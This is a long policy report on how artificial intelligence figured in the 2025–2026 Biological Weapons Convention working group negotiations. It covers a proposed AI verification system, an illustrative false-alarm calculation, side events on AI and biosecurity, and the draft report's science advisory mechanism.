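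An analyst would have to look for the innocent explanations first. This requires knowledge of microbiology and the country concerned, and access to the original records. Researchers are exploring machine learning as an aid to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors nuclear material. The agency is a limited model for the BWC, however, because it has its own inspectors and agreed procedures, and the BWC has neither. SIPRI also points out that there is no agreed way to assess an AI-generated finding, contest it or act on it.

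National intelligence agencies could do the analysis instead, and some probably do similar work already. But Trump said everyone could trust the proposed system, and other governments would have little reason to accept an agency's conclusions, particularly if it kept its evidence secret.

In CBW Events, Guthrie raised two related problems with a shared system. If governments trained it on classified information, someone might extract or leak that information. People might also distrust its outputs, because they usually cannot see how an AI system produced them. Leaving out classified data would largely solve the first problem, but it would also remove some of the best evidence about secret programmes. The second problem is easier to manage when the system points an analyst to a document, such as a purchase record, than when it only gives a score.

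Filippa Lentzos, a researcher at King's College London, argued in *Statement on Biological Weapons* (2025) that states should define what verification is for before designing the tools. She wrote the statement for the First Committee, where a speaker from Pace University delivered it five days before the American statement. Defining the purpose first matters because a system meant to find large production plants could rely heavily on satellite images and trade data, while one meant to find a small research project would need laboratory records or scientific papers.

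Lentzos thought AI could find patterns in research and production, detect anomalies and help with open sources without compromising legitimate research or commercial secrets. But she insisted that it could only add to declarations, consultations and on-site assessment, not replace them. She cited a study by King's College London and VERTIC, a non-governmental organisation that works on verification, which found that no single measure can ensure compliance. She recommended starting with modest steps, such as practising consultations and testing verification techniques in the field.

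### An invented example

The need for on-site follow-up becomes clearer with numbers. The ones below are invented, because nobody has published error rates for an AI system that verifies the BWC. Suppose the software examines 10,000 sites, of which 5 are violating the treaty. It correctly flags 90 per cent of the violators and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the innocent sites. On average, the results would be:

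| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In violation | 4.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Innocent | about 100 | about 9,895 | 9,995 |
| Total | about 104 | about 9,896 | 10,000 |

So the software would flag 4 or 5 sites correctly and roughly 100 wrongly. Only about 4 per cent of the flagged sites would be in violation, even though the software wrongly flags just 1 per cent of innocent sites.

The software would still be very useful for choosing which sites to inspect, provided that there were inspectors to visit them. If inspectors visited 104 sites at random, they would find a violator about once in every 19 rounds of visits. If they visited the flagged sites instead, they would find 4 or 5 in a single round.

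Catching more violators would hardly change the share of flags that are correct. Even if the software caught all five, it would still raise about 100 false alarms. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent would help much more, because it would leave about 10 false alarms and make nearly a third of all flags correct. A developer might achieve this by requiring stronger evidence for a flag, but the software would then probably miss more violators.

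Analysts could also reduce the number of visits by asking questions first. If they cleared 90 of the 100 innocent sites using written answers and public records, about 15 sites would need a visit, which a small inspectorate could manage far more easily. But a government with a secret programme would prepare convincing answers, so analysts might clear a guilty site too.

A visit might not settle the matter either, since the same equipment can serve peaceful or hostile purposes. Inspectors would need to take samples, interview staff and compare the site's records with its equipment. This requires the host government's agreement or a treaty obliging it to let them in. AI would identify sites to inspect, but states would still have to negotiate the right of access that the United States rejected in 2001.

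If the software repeated the exercise every year and its errors were random, it would flag about 490 different innocent sites within five years. A leak of any of these flags could start a dispute like the one over laboratories in Ukraine.

The real figures could easily be worse than the invented ones. Developers would have very few known weapons programmes to test the software on, so they could not measure its detection rate with any confidence. SIPRI adds that social media, early research papers and genetic databases are incomplete and easy to misread out of context. A government that knew which data the software used could also keep evidence of its programme out of them. The example assumes that all five violators are among the 10,000 sites, but a secret laboratory might not be on the list.

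### A political opening or an empty promise

Fluegel and Zanders agree that the proposal contained little technical substance but disagree about whether that mattered. Four days before the seventh session, Fluegel argued that experts were paying too much attention to the details of the system and too little to the change in American rhetoric. The United States was now calling for verification after long resisting it, Russia had welcomed the idea, and the Working Group already existed as a place to discuss it. Trump's interest in AI and in exporting American technology might also keep the administration engaged.

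On this view, delegates should have mentioned the president's message at the December session, even without a concrete plan, and later proposed uses of AI that suited both the United States and the treaty. Fluegel suggested that the United States could supply poorer countries with AI tools for biomedical research and confidence-building reports. That would turn the verification proposal into an offer of access under Article X. The offer might appeal to governments that want technology, but some could object to depending on American suppliers that a later administration could restrict.

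Zanders, writing in January 2026 after seeing what the United States brought to Geneva, was much less hopeful. He thought a serious initiative would have come with a concept note, a working paper or an official who could explain it. The passage in Trump's speech also came between criticisms of other countries and of the UN itself, which made it an odd way to invite cooperation. The side event offered mostly introductory material on AI and barely discussed verification.

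Events in December supported Zanders's view of the verification system. Fluegel had warned that the opportunity would be lost if nobody turned the speech into a dialogue, and the Working Group held no recorded discussion of the system. This was partly because the Chair had banned general statements, but the United States could still have submitted a paper. DiNanno's list was somewhat closer to Fluegel's broader advice. It concentrated on reports, national capabilities and other uses outside verification, roughly the areas where Fluegel had thought cooperation would be easiest.

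SIPRI saw Trump's promise as part of a longer pattern in which governments are drawn to technology as a possible substitute for verification institutions. It judged that by March 2026, AI-enabled verification had "not progressed beyond exploratory discussion" within the BWC. SIPRI thought AI could worsen disagreements about compliance without common standards for choosing data and testing models.

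### Follow-up from Washington in 2026

No known public American document from 2026 explains how the verification system would work. In August 2026, The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats* reported that the administration was reviving domestic biosecurity efforts, years after cutting the departments responsible, because of growing fears that AI could enable biological attacks. These efforts could protect the United States against an attack without giving other states parties a way to check compliance.

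Trump met President Xi Jinping of China on 24 September 2026, a year and a day after the speech. NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit*, published that day, urged the two presidents to begin filling a "leadership vacuum" on advances in AI, especially those that affect biological weapons.

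## 2026: AI in the Chair's remarks and the last negotiating sessions

The Working Group met for one week in February 2026 and another in August. In CBW Events' daily reports on the two sessions, the Chair, Frederico Meyer, is the only person recorded as speaking about AI in the plenary. He opened the August session by citing recent research on AI-designed viruses. The reports do not mention any delegation raising AI in connection with a paragraph of the draft. Governments and outside organisations discussed AI much more at side events.

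### February: drafting, and an American event on industry

At the eighth session, which began on 9 February, a delegation had up to three minutes for its first comment on a paragraph and two minutes for each further comment. A general statement on AI would have used up the time a delegation needed to address the paragraph under discussion.

Delegates spent a good part of the week on scientific advice, and discussed how to organise it more than the science itself. On 12 February they dealt mostly with the science advisory mechanism, including how to keep its experts independent of governments. Guthrie noted in the CBW Events reports that many speakers had no direct experience of science advice, and that delegates had different ideas of how governments would use the mechanism's reports. Several people and organisations had taught diplomats about science advice before the 2022 Review Conference,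 but perhaps only a handful of those diplomats were still taking part by February. Delegates without that background might find it harder to see why experts would need to examine a fast-moving subject such as AI at short notice.

At lunchtime that day, the US State Department held a side event called "BWC Industry and AI". UNODA announced it as an industry panel on how to use AI to improve the BWC and how to identify and manage biological risks from advances in AI. This description gave more weight to the risks than the publicity for the US event in December 2025, which had focused mainly on AI as a tool against biological weapons. The daily report on that afternoon's plenary does not mention the side event.

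Guthrie nearly subtitled the final report on the session "arguing over phrasing while biothreats develop". He decided this would sound more pessimistic than the situation deserved, though he thought it was partly true. Six months later the Chair made a similar argument to the delegations, using AI as the example.

### The Chair's opening remarks

When the ninth session opened on 17 August, Meyer said that the environment in which the BWC operated was changing rapidly and pointed to reports that AI had designed viruses not previously seen in nature. According to CBW Events, he said this showed that AI and biology were together "creating new security challenges" as well as "important opportunities for scientific and medical progress". He warned of a possible gap between what the technology could do and governments' collective ability to understand how to govern it and prevent misuse, and said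 that closing this gap was "precisely why our work here matters".

Meyer then noted that the Working Group had ten days left, five of them that week, and asked any delegation that disliked a passage in the draft to propose "clear and concrete alternative wording". He used AI as a reason to finish the existing text, and in the passages that CBW Events quotes, he did not ask delegations to add anything about AI to it.

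Meyer's remarks combined the risk and benefit framings. They did not include the access framing, since he spoke of opportunities for science and medicine without discussing which countries would get them. The remarks were more explicit than his December 2025 speech, in which he referred only to weapons conceived with old or new tools. He was speaking as Chair, so his words did not commit any state party to a view on AI.

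### The research behind the remarks

Meyer did not name the research in the quoted remarks but was probably referring to work by scientists at Stanford University that had been in the news since 6 August. The timing and wording both fit. A *Scientific American* article by Kovac, *AI just created a virus not found in nature and scientists are worried*, appeared ten days before the session.

The scientists used AI to design complete virus genomes, the full sets of genetic instructions that a virus needs to reproduce. In the BBC News report *Artificial Intelligence used to design brand new viruses*, Gallagher (2026) writes that 16 of the viruses were fully functional and could replicate in the laboratory. It was the first time AI had designed whole genomes that worked. The viruses infect bacteria and pose no threat to people. Kovac writes that the AI tool was Evo 2, which suggests genome designs,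 and that the target was the bacterium *E. coli*.

The aim was medical, since viruses that kill bacteria might treat infections that no longer respond to antibiotics. Euronews put this use in its headline, *Scientists create first AI-designed viruses to fight drug resistance* (2026). Gallagher reports that the work was called a "very significant turning point" in science, but also that experts warned of "urgent" safety and security concerns. Meyer's two-sided description therefore summarized the coverage fairly. His point about governance had also appeared in the news a week before the session, when Pappas reported in *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses* that research was outpacing the rules for biology designed by AI.

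Experts had pointed to a limit of design tools in 2024 and 2025, and the result weakens that limit only for viruses that infect bacteria. It does not show that AI can design a virus that would spread among people, which would have to enter human cells and survive the immune system. The sixteen working viruses show that the approach can work, but how reliable it is depends on how many other designs failed.

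### Would agreement close the gap?

Meyer's argument assumed that finishing the draft would help governments keep up with AI. It would plausibly help them understand AI developments, because the science advisory mechanism could explain what a result like the Stanford one means. Delegations without their own specialists would probably benefit most. The assumption is less plausible for preventing misuse, because the mechanism would only give advice.

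The timetable is a further difficulty. When Meyer spoke, the news coverage of the viruses was less than two weeks old, but the Working Group had been meeting for more than three years, and its recommendations would have no effect until the Tenth Review Conference accepted them in 2027. Meyer told the plenary that it might have to find ways for that conference to put some decisions into practice immediately. Otherwise, they might have to wait for the Eleventh, in 2032. CBW Events does not report that he connected this point with AI, but acting immediately may be the most practical response to the gap he described.

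Urgency was also unlikely to settle the remaining disputes, because they concerned matters such as economic sanctions, the role of consensus and the powers of the annual meeting, rather than whether AI was dangerous. A delegation could agree with everything Meyer said about AI and still refuse a paragraph on sanctions. A delegation that wanted easier access to technology could even cite the opportunities he mentioned as a reason to hold out for stronger wording on cooperation.

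The remarks had no visible effect that day. Delegations kept objecting to the yellow text, and a small-group meeting in the afternoon achieved little. According to the United Nations transcript, Meyer told delegations that he might as well bring a tape recorder because he kept hearing the same thing. He then sent everyone home early to think about whether they wanted to be serious.

### From concepts to drafting

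Guthrie wrote after the ninth session that the conceptual discussions of earlier years, on subjects such as the role of science advice, had given way to "much more legalistic discussions of formulating text". NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* describes the same shift more favourably, as a move from broad discussion to productive compromises. NTI credits the small groups with measurable progress, particularly on the science mechanism. NTI has campaigned on the risks of AI in biology, but its article on the session mentions only scientific and technological advances in general.

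The shift partly resulted from the schedule. Most of the draft was provisionally agreed, so the Chair had little reason to reopen general debate, and the remaining differences were about particular words. Governments had also submitted almost nothing new to discuss. When the session opened, the only working paper was from Iran, on prohibiting attacks on peaceful medical and biological facilities.

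The way the work was organised made it even harder to introduce a new subject. On 19 August Meyer divided the open paragraphs into seven clusters and sent delegations to separate rooms to negotiate five of them. In the transcript, United Nations' *5th Meeting, 9th Session of the Working Group*, he reads out the clusters almost entirely as paragraph numbers. The clusters covered sanctions, confidence-building, verification, the cooperation fund, science, consensus and the annual meeting. None was about AI, so a delegation that wanted to discuss it would have had to connect it to a disputed sentence in one of the clusters.

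On 21 August Meyer repeatedly discouraged additions. According to the United Nations transcript of the morning meeting, he compared new proposals to decorations on a Christmas tree and asked delegations to accept or reject what the facilitators had brought. Speakers that morning did not mention AI, although they discussed verification, confidence-building reports and scientific advice, the topics under which earlier meetings and experts had most often raised it. The Dutch facilitator on verification said the text deliberately avoided prescribing too much of what experts should discuss, which leaves them free to discuss AI.

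Delegations may have discussed AI in the closed groups, which leave no public record. But small delegations could not attend them all. According to the United Nations transcript of the final meeting, Australia said it was seeing one text for the first time because it could not be in every room, and Spain had missed the talks on a paragraph about the science mechanism. A government with one or two diplomats in Geneva would probably have spent its time on the paragraphs it cared about most.

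The drafting still mattered for AI because the rules for temporary expert groups would affect how quickly BWC members could respond to research like Stanford's.

### AI at the side events

UNODA's programme for August 2026 includes three side events with AI in the title or subtitle, compared with one known in August 2025. The table lists them alongside the other occasions in 2026 when speakers or organisers raised AI.

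| Date | Occasion | Who raised AI | Framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 February | Side event, "BWC Industry and AI" | United States | Benefit and risk |
| 17 August | Opening of the ninth session | Meyer, as Chair | Benefit and risk |
| 17 August | Simulation of an AI-enabled biological threat | UNODA and AI Safety Asia | Mainly risk |
| 19 August | Side event, "Strengthening BWC Implementation with AI Tools" | United States and Germany | Benefit |
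| 20 August | Side event, "Frontier AI and Emerging Biological Risk" | Simon Institute for Longterm Governance | Risk |
| 21 August | Dialogue on practical tools | UNIDIR and the Implementation Support Unit | Benefit and risk |

The organisers of the first day's simulation invited diplomats without a technical background to work in teams on a fast-moving health emergency and then relate it to current BWC debates. Thirty-three sponsored experts from developing states parties also attended the session, so the side events could reach people from outside the Geneva missions.

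The event of 19 August was the clearest continuation of the American interest in AI. The organisers distinguished practical uses that were possible soon from those that would have to wait for more mature models and more useful data. This was more cautious than the president's 2025 promise of a verification system, and the announcement did not mention verification. Germany helped organise the event, which shows that the United States had found at least one government willing to promote AI for carrying out the treaty, though not that Germany supported the verification system.

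On 20 August the Simon Institute, a non-governmental organisation, brought AI developers together with the delegations. The announced speakers came from OpenAI and Anthropic, two American AI companies, and from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in China, along with Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. In August 2023, none of the panel speakers in the science debate had come from a company or laboratory that develops AI. The organisers stated that the most advanced AI was beginning to lower the planning and practical know-how barriers to misusing biology. Experts had long treated the need for such know-how as one of the main safeguards. The organisers also promised to cover what the evidence did not yet support and to leave time to discuss how the BWC might respond.

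The 45-minute event started at 9 a.m., an hour before the day's formal session. The delegations had two days left and were already working in closed groups on fixed paragraphs. Any idea they took from the developers would have been more useful in 2023 or 2024, when the Working Group was still deciding what its measures should cover.

None of the announcements presented AI as a technology that developing states should be able to obtain. Meanwhile, delegations were arguing in the plenary about restrictions on technology transfers in general, but the discussions of AI and of access were mostly separate.

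### The UNIDIR dialogues

UNIDIR and the Implementation Support Unit held two dialogues on 20 and 21 August, one on scientific advice and the other on practical tools. According to UNIDIR (2026), the first drew on the experience of existing advisory bodies, including the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board and the board that advises the OPCW on chemical weapons.

The OPCW's board has 25 members, the maximum that delegations had accepted in February for the BWC's smaller expert committee. Its members serve as individuals for rotating terms, with an informal balance of regions and of men and women. Speakers said that when members disagree, such a board can legitimately record the dissenting views openly, and that this is often more useful than forcing a consensus. They also stressed that scientific advice has an effect only after someone has translated it for diplomats, for example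 in short briefs and informal briefings. Translation would matter more for a report on AI than for most, since few delegates know both biology and computing. The speakers agreed that the BWC's mechanism should be strictly advisory.

The second dialogue was more concrete, and two of the tools presented there involved AI. RAND, a US research organisation, is applying a graded risk scale to AI-enabled biological tools, such as protein-design software, to identify the most dangerous capabilities early without restricting responsible research as a whole. A government could use the scale to decide which models need safeguards. The scale might also ease some of the conflict over access, because an exporter could justify withholding a few high-risk tools while sharing the rest. But governments would first have to trust the ratings, and developing states might want a say in how RAND or any other body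 assigned them.

The other project, VERIBIO, uses AI for verification. Researchers at the University of Hamburg and the Technical University of Hamburg are studying how to monitor an industrial plant that grows bacteria without exposing confidential details of its process. Their software learns what "fingerprint" to expect from a bacterial strain and flags departures from it, which could mean that someone has replaced the declared strain with one that produces a harmful agent.

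This method is closer to real verification than most of the uses the United States had listed in December 2025, because an outside body could use it to check a state's declaration. It also addresses the objection that inspections would reveal commercial secrets. But the research is at an early stage, and the method would work only at a plant that had agreed to monitoring.

As UNIDIR describes them, the remaining tools did not depend on AI. The World Health Organization's tool helps governments find gaps in their oversight of biological risks. IBBIS, which works on DNA screening, offers suppliers an open-source tool for checking orders. VERTIC and King's College London had mapped the steps from acquiring an agent to making a weapon, identified the signs that each step might leave, and tested which measures would detect them. They found that the BWC's existing confidence-building measures left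 important gaps. Developers of AI tools could use such work to decide which signs to look for. Speakers thought the tools as a group could support national implementation and confidence-building now, and inform a verification system later.

### Before the tenth session

The facilitators planned to continue informal consultations after August, and the tenth session is scheduled for 7–11 December. The United Nations timetable, *Working Group on the strengthening of the Biological Weapons Convention, 10th session*, places it in Tempus, a temporary building at the Palais des Nations. Guthrie noted in August that the small meeting rooms below the Assembly Hall made the clusters more effective than they would have been in Tempus, so negotiators may find parallel talks harder to arrange in December.

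Outside commentary continued to address AI. In a UNIDIR commentary of 25 November, *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, Khotcholava (2026) listed AI-enabled risks alongside threats to agriculture and to military equipment and supplies, and argued that measures to strengthen the treaty must cover the full range. This view of AI as one danger among several fits more easily with general wording than with a separate section on AI.

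On his last working day in Geneva, Leonardo Bencini of Italy, who presided over the Review Conference that created the Working Group, had warned delegations about December. He was optimistic, but said that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding" and that states would return to where they stood in 2021.

Guthrie reported that some individual delegates were already wondering whether to pursue similar work under the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons. Scientific advice under the Protocol could help investigate alleged use, and the experts giving it might well examine AI. But the Protocol has no equivalent of the Convention's Article X, so states that want a share in AI would lose their main legal argument for it and would have good reason to oppose the move.

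The December session will use up the Working Group's remaining days, and the Meeting of States Parties that follows is due to set the dates of the Tenth Review Conference.

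## What the draft report says about new technology

Delegations will begin the tenth session with Rev.7 of the draft report, a 33-page text that the BWC's support unit circulated on 27 August 2026. If they adopt it, the Tenth Review Conference will receive recommendations on three topics that could each involve AI: how governments should follow new science, who should advise them and what a future group on verification should study.

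The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), dated 1 October, is the text that delegations have been revising since. Its usual phrases are "emerging and converging technologies" and "scientific and technological developments relevant to the Convention", and it does not use the terms "artificial intelligence", "synthetic biology" or "gene editing". "Converging" describes separate fields growing together, as computing and biology are doing, so the wording covers AI fairly clearly.

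The passages on science that delegations read out in the plenary in August 2026 do not mention AI either, and the accounts of the session record no proposal to add it. Because delegations mainly read out paragraphs they still had to settle, Rev.7 could mention AI elsewhere, but that would be surprising.

### From nine pages to 33

The earliest texts concerned the science advisory mechanism. UNODA lists two from August 2023. CRP.4 is the Chair's compilation of states' proposals for the mechanism, and CRP.5 is a "food for thought" paper by the Friends of the Chair. The Friends circulated draft elements in 2024, and the Chair tried and failed to get the mechanism adopted that December.

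The nine-page rolling text of 7 August 2025 set out proposed measures on several topics. Some paragraphs referred to particular technologies, and several delegates asked for "technology-agnostic" wording. The references were gone by 1 October, presumably because the Chair removed them in response. The accounts of the debate do not identify the technologies, so it is unclear whether AI was among them.

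The October draft had 33 pages, 20 of them on the cooperation and science mechanisms. Every later draft listed in the CBW Events catalogue has had between 29 and 33 pages. Delegations have mostly argued over the wording of the same set of measures.

### The general measures on science

Annex I of the October draft has seven paragraphs on science, numbered 8 to 14. Two passages in its section on verification could also apply to AI.

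| Paragraph in October 2025 | What it provides for | Possible use for AI | Position after August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Voluntary codes of conduct, ethics education and awareness-raising | Training for scientists who build or use biological models | No decision reported |
| 9 | A welcome for the Tianjin guidelines | A model for such codes | Disputed |
| 10 | Vigilance over emerging and converging technologies, and sharing of national approaches | A paper on how one country oversees design tools | No decision reported |
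| 11 | Voluntary sharing of views on opportunities and risks, including for verification | A paper on AI as a monitoring tool | No decision reported |
| 12 | Voluntary foresight, to give early warning of technologies open to misuse | Forecasts of what design tools will be able to do | No decision reported |
| 13 | National measures against intentional misuse | Rules for AI developers | No decision reported |
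| 14 | Expert views gathered by the support unit | A panel that includes AI developers | No decision reported |
| 24(c) | Study of developments that affect verification | AI-assisted verification | List partly rewritten; the fate of this item is unclear |
| 26 | Voluntary trials of verification measures with industry | A test of monitoring software at a plant | No decision reported |

A paragraph listed as "No decision reported" may or may not be green, because CBW Events reports that delegations turned most of the yellow paragraphs green on the first day of the August session but gives only a few examples.

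Some of the science paragraphs may also have disappeared. The list of subjects for the verification group moved from paragraph 24 in October 2025 to paragraph 18 by August 2026, so negotiators must have cut, merged or moved at least six of the paragraphs before it. Seven of the paragraphs before it in the October version were about science.

Most of these measures would change little. Under paragraphs 10 and 11, governments would share their experience and opinions in working papers, which they can already do. Paragraph 14 would give the support unit a task, but only "within existing mandates and available resources". The BWC has always relied on ad hoc panels and occasional national papers for scientific input (International Science Council, 2025), and paragraph 14 would largely continue that practice.

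Paragraph 13 comes closest to regulating AI developers. Under it, states "should take into account" national circumstances and relevant international instruments while they develop measures against misuse. This wording implies that states will develop some measures but sets no minimum, so a government could comply without regulating AI developers. The paragraph also covers only the intentional misuse of biology, so it would not apply to a company that carelessly released a dangerous model unless someone then deliberately used the model to cause harm.

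### The Tianjin guidelines

The Tianjin guidelines, the model for scientists' codes of conduct, grew out of a working paper that China and Pakistan submitted in 2016. According to a United Nations document, Tianjin University, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the InterAcademy Partnership then hosted detailed discussions on high-level guidelines. The United States now wants to leave the guidelines out of the report, although an American university helped develop them.

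China's disarmament ambassador, Li Song, presented the guidelines to a BWC meeting in September 2021. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Pakistan Press BWC on New Guidelines*, China and Pakistan wanted "all stakeholders" to endorse them at the Ninth Review Conference. The October 2025 draft used a weaker verb, saying states would "welcome" the guidelines as one of the useful models, and by August 2026 states would only "acknowledge" them.

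CBW Events records four positions on 17 August. The United States proposed deleting the sentence, and Russia disagreed, at least in part. China said that earlier text had used "endorse" and that "acknowledge" was as far as it could go. Iran wanted to "take note" of the guidelines, which is even weaker. The reports on the rest of the week do not mention a settlement.

The guidelines are voluntary, and no delegation is reported to have objected to responsible science itself. But once the draft referred to a specific document, governments had something specific to oppose. A reference to AI might cause similar trouble. The comparison is loose, because the guidelines are named after a Chinese city and came from a Chinese initiative, while no single government sponsors AI.

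### The proposed group on verification

The October draft would create the open-ended working group on compliance and verification that delegations had discussed in August 2025. The group would consider mandatory declarations, on-site and off-site checks, investigations of alleged violations, and whether the BWC needs its own organisation. Under paragraph 24(c), it would also study scientific developments that could affect proposed verification measures or make new ones possible.

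That item would be the natural place to discuss the AI system that President Trump offered in September 2025. Under another paragraph, verification methods should provide "credible evidence" of compliance or non-compliance in a timely and efficient way. AI might well make analysis faster, but an alert that nobody could explain would hardly count as credible evidence. The trials in paragraph 26 would be a good way to measure how often such alerts are wrong.

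In August 2026 delegations rewrote part of the list. According to the United Nations transcript, the Dutch facilitator proposed three new items to replace two old ones, and the plenary accepted them on 21 August. They follow Article I of the treaty:

- prohibited activities
- agents and toxins, including their quantities
- equipment and means of delivery

The old items were (b) and (c) of the renumbered paragraph. This does not prove the October item on scientific developments was removed, because negotiators may have since reordered the list.

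If it has gone, the group could still discuss AI, though less directly. Developing a biological weapon is a prohibited activity whatever software someone uses, even though a model that designs a toxin is not a biological agent and would be hard to class as a means of delivery. Using AI to design weapons therefore fits the new list better than using it for inspections.

Two other disputes could affect AI-assisted verification. The United States raised questions about whether measures might be legally binding. India wanted any verification arrangements to apply in an "equal and non-discriminatory manner". Software that relies on public sources might have trouble meeting India's standard, since it would reveal far more about countries that publish a lot than about secretive ones. India did not make this point about AI.

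The group would report to the Eleventh Review Conference, due in 2032, unless states parties called a special conference sooner. Even if the group quickly agreed on a role for AI, governments would normally have to wait until 2032, seven years after Trump's speech, to adopt it.

### How the science mechanism would work

The general measures mostly encourage governments to pay attention to science. The science advisory mechanism, in Annex III, would employ people's time to do it. In the BWC Working Group's October draft it has three parts:

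- The Review Group is the open body. Each state party may nominate one expert, and the group meets for four days a year to write a broad review of its topics.
- The Reporting Committee is the small body, with up to 25 experts. It takes the review, studies the same topics in two three-day meetings a year and writes findings and recommendations.
- Temporary working groups, with no more than 15 members each, examine narrow questions that need specialists from outside.

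All three would work by consensus, but their reports would include minority views, as delegates had urged in 2024.

The mechanism would only advise. Its tasks include reporting on developments that pose a significant risk and on those that could help implement the treaty, so it could present AI as a risk, a help, or both. It would also share information on developments to help countries build their own expertise, which is closer to the access framing. It would advise on the governance of science and technology too, so it could compare different countries' rules for AI models.

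The membership rules fit AI less well. Members of the Reporting Committee would come from universities, research institutions, companies in the biological industry, and defence and military organisations. An AI researcher at a university would qualify easily, but someone who tests biological risks at an AI company might not unless governments interpreted "biological industry" broadly. Temporary groups would be more flexible, because their chair could invite specialists from industry and elsewhere. All members would have to be citizens of states parties.

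The steering group of the cooperation mechanism in Annex II would coordinate with the science mechanism to identify discoveries that open up new ways for states to cooperate. If experts concluded that a disease-forecasting model was useful, for instance, the steering group could encourage projects to help more countries use it. This is the draft's most practical way of turning scientific advice into access to technology, though it depends on voluntary donations and on a state asking for a project.

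### Changes made in August 2026

Delegations spent part of the August session discussing who should receive the scientific reports and how often. According to the United Nations transcript, Russia, Iran and Cuba resisted annual reports to the Meeting of States Parties on 18 August. Russia argued that Article XII still makes the Review Conference responsible for reviewing new science. Iran wanted the committee's report to go to the Review Group, which would then advise the conference.

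The United Kingdom replied that holding five annual reports for one conference would seriously undermine the advice. Panama noted that nobody expected cooperation projects to wait five years for approval, and Singapore wanted reports every year. CBW Events (2024) had already observed that many states parties have long thought a brief review every five years is not enough.

AI illustrates this argument, since the limit on virus design that the experts in Trieste described in 2024 had weakened by August 2026. An assessment written soon after one Review Conference could easily be out of date well before the next.

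The two sides reached a compromise on 19 August. According to CBW Events, the Review Group will report to states parties every year, and the Review Conference will receive a compilation covering five years. The three paragraphs on this are now green. CBW Events does not mention any requirement for the annual meeting to discuss the reports it receives.

A smaller change may allow the mechanism to warn states parties about a new AI tool without being asked. The 18 August text had it report to them "upon their request", but the wording that CBW Events quotes from the next day is "consistent with its terms of reference", which probably replaced that condition. The August text also included identifying and prioritising developments among the mechanism's tasks, while the October version had only monitoring, assessing and reporting.

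Other changes to the mechanism were:

- Topics: the Review Group will discuss topics assigned by the Review Conference and any others that states parties approve. In October 2025 the annual meeting could choose topics only within the broad theme that a conference had set. The new paragraph is green.
- Temporary groups: these "may be established for a specific time". This paragraph is also green, so delegations have accepted that the mechanism can have such groups.
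- Meetings: the formal ones will take place in person in Geneva, but the Reporting Committee may also meet informally online as often as it needs to.
- Vacancies: the Review Conference will draw up a list of replacement experts, and states parties can meet informally to fill a seat.

Progress on science sometimes depended on disputes over other parts of the text. On 18 August Russia refused to accept the paragraph on topics until other delegations accepted paragraph 16 of Annex I. Judging by how the paragraph numbers had shifted, paragraph 16 is probably the mandate of the verification group. Russia accepted the paragraph on topics three days later.

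Delegations have not settled the role of consensus. On 21 August they agreed on two paragraphs about the Reporting Committee only after leaving "by consensus" in brackets. They also disagree on how to mention regional and gender balance in the choice of experts. Most speakers wanted equitable geographical representation, while the United States wanted none of the bracketed wording. Uganda said it would be shocked if a group with no members from countries like its own discussed outbreaks that affected Uganda.

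### Conflicts of interest

A dispute over conflicts of interest is particularly relevant to AI because many of the people who best understand the most advanced models work for, or own shares in, the companies that sell them. Under the draft paragraph, each expert on the committee or a temporary group would have to declare any activity that might affect their impartiality.

Russia saw no need for experts to declare their interests. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate argued that the nominating government should take responsibility, and that others could use groundless accusations to block the experts' work. Meyer asked repeatedly what would happen to someone who lied, and whether the other states should blame the scientist or the country. France suggested that experts make their declarations before they are appointed, and Peru suggested that they continue to do so throughout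 their terms. India proposed making the declarations voluntary.

Canada, whose delegate has a scientific background, said that such declarations are routine and are not a punishment. The United States added that an expert without any conflict might be less useful than one with experience. Requiring declarations is probably the best approach for AI. Excluding everyone with ties to the industry would deprive the mechanism of a great deal of knowledge, but governments would need to know about the ties to judge the advice. The delegations did not mention AI companies in this exchange, and the reports on the rest of the session do not record an agreement.

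### Following one question through the system

Suppose a government wants to know whether widely available AI design tools could propose toxins that DNA suppliers' checks would miss. The table follows this question through the mechanism, using the October 2025 text with the changes reported from August 2026. States parties have not yet set the dates of the Tenth Review Conference, so the example assumes that it ends on 10 December 2027.

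| Step | Body | Agreement needed | Earliest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt the draft report | Working Group | Consensus | 11 December 2026 |
| Create the mechanism, appoint the committee and assign the question | Tenth Review Conference | Consensus | 10 December 2027 |
| Nominate experts to the Review Group | Each government | None | 8 February 2028, when the 60 days allowed run out |
| Write a broad review | Review Group | Consensus, with minority views | February or March 2028 |
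| Write findings and recommendations | Reporting Committee | Consensus, with minority views | Later in 2028 |
| Send the advice to states parties | Review Group | Unclear | Late 2028 or early 2029 |

The last date is uncertain because of the August compromise. The mechanism now reports "through the Review Group", which has only one formal meeting a year, and the October schedule puts that meeting before the committee's two meetings. A day earlier, in response to Iran's proposal, Germany had pointed out that the group might have no chance to consider the committee's report if the committee finished after the group had met. States might have the findings by the end of 2028 if the group could pass them on by email or in an online meeting, but they would wait until early 2029 if the group had to discuss them in person.

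Under the October text, the experts meet in closed sessions, and the support unit "may" post their findings online but does not have to. A government could receive an answer that a DNA supplier never saw. There would be good reasons to withhold details that might help an attacker, but suppliers would need at least the main conclusion to improve their checks.

If the Review Conference chose other topics, states parties could approve the question later. If they next met in December 2028, the Review Group could take up the question in early 2029, and the advice would arrive about a year later than in the table.

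A temporary group could go into more depth but would need further approval. Under the October draft, the Reporting Committee recommends such a group and the mechanism's chair proposes it to states parties. The proposal then goes through a written silence procedure and passes unless a government objects by a deadline. The list of members goes through a second silence procedure, and the group also needs funding. One government could therefore stop the study or object to the people chosen for it. If the committee made its recommendation in mid-2028, a report before 2029 would be very unlikely.

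Four days a year is also a short time for an open group of perhaps dozens of experts to cover several topics. The academies' trial allowed two days in Trieste for AI alone. A narrow question, like the one about DNA suppliers, would be much more likely to get a useful answer than a request to review AI and biology in general.

### The chemical weapons comparison

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has already completed such a study. Its temporary working group on AI started in 2025 and reported in 2026. Throughout that time, the BWC's members were still negotiating whether to have a science mechanism.

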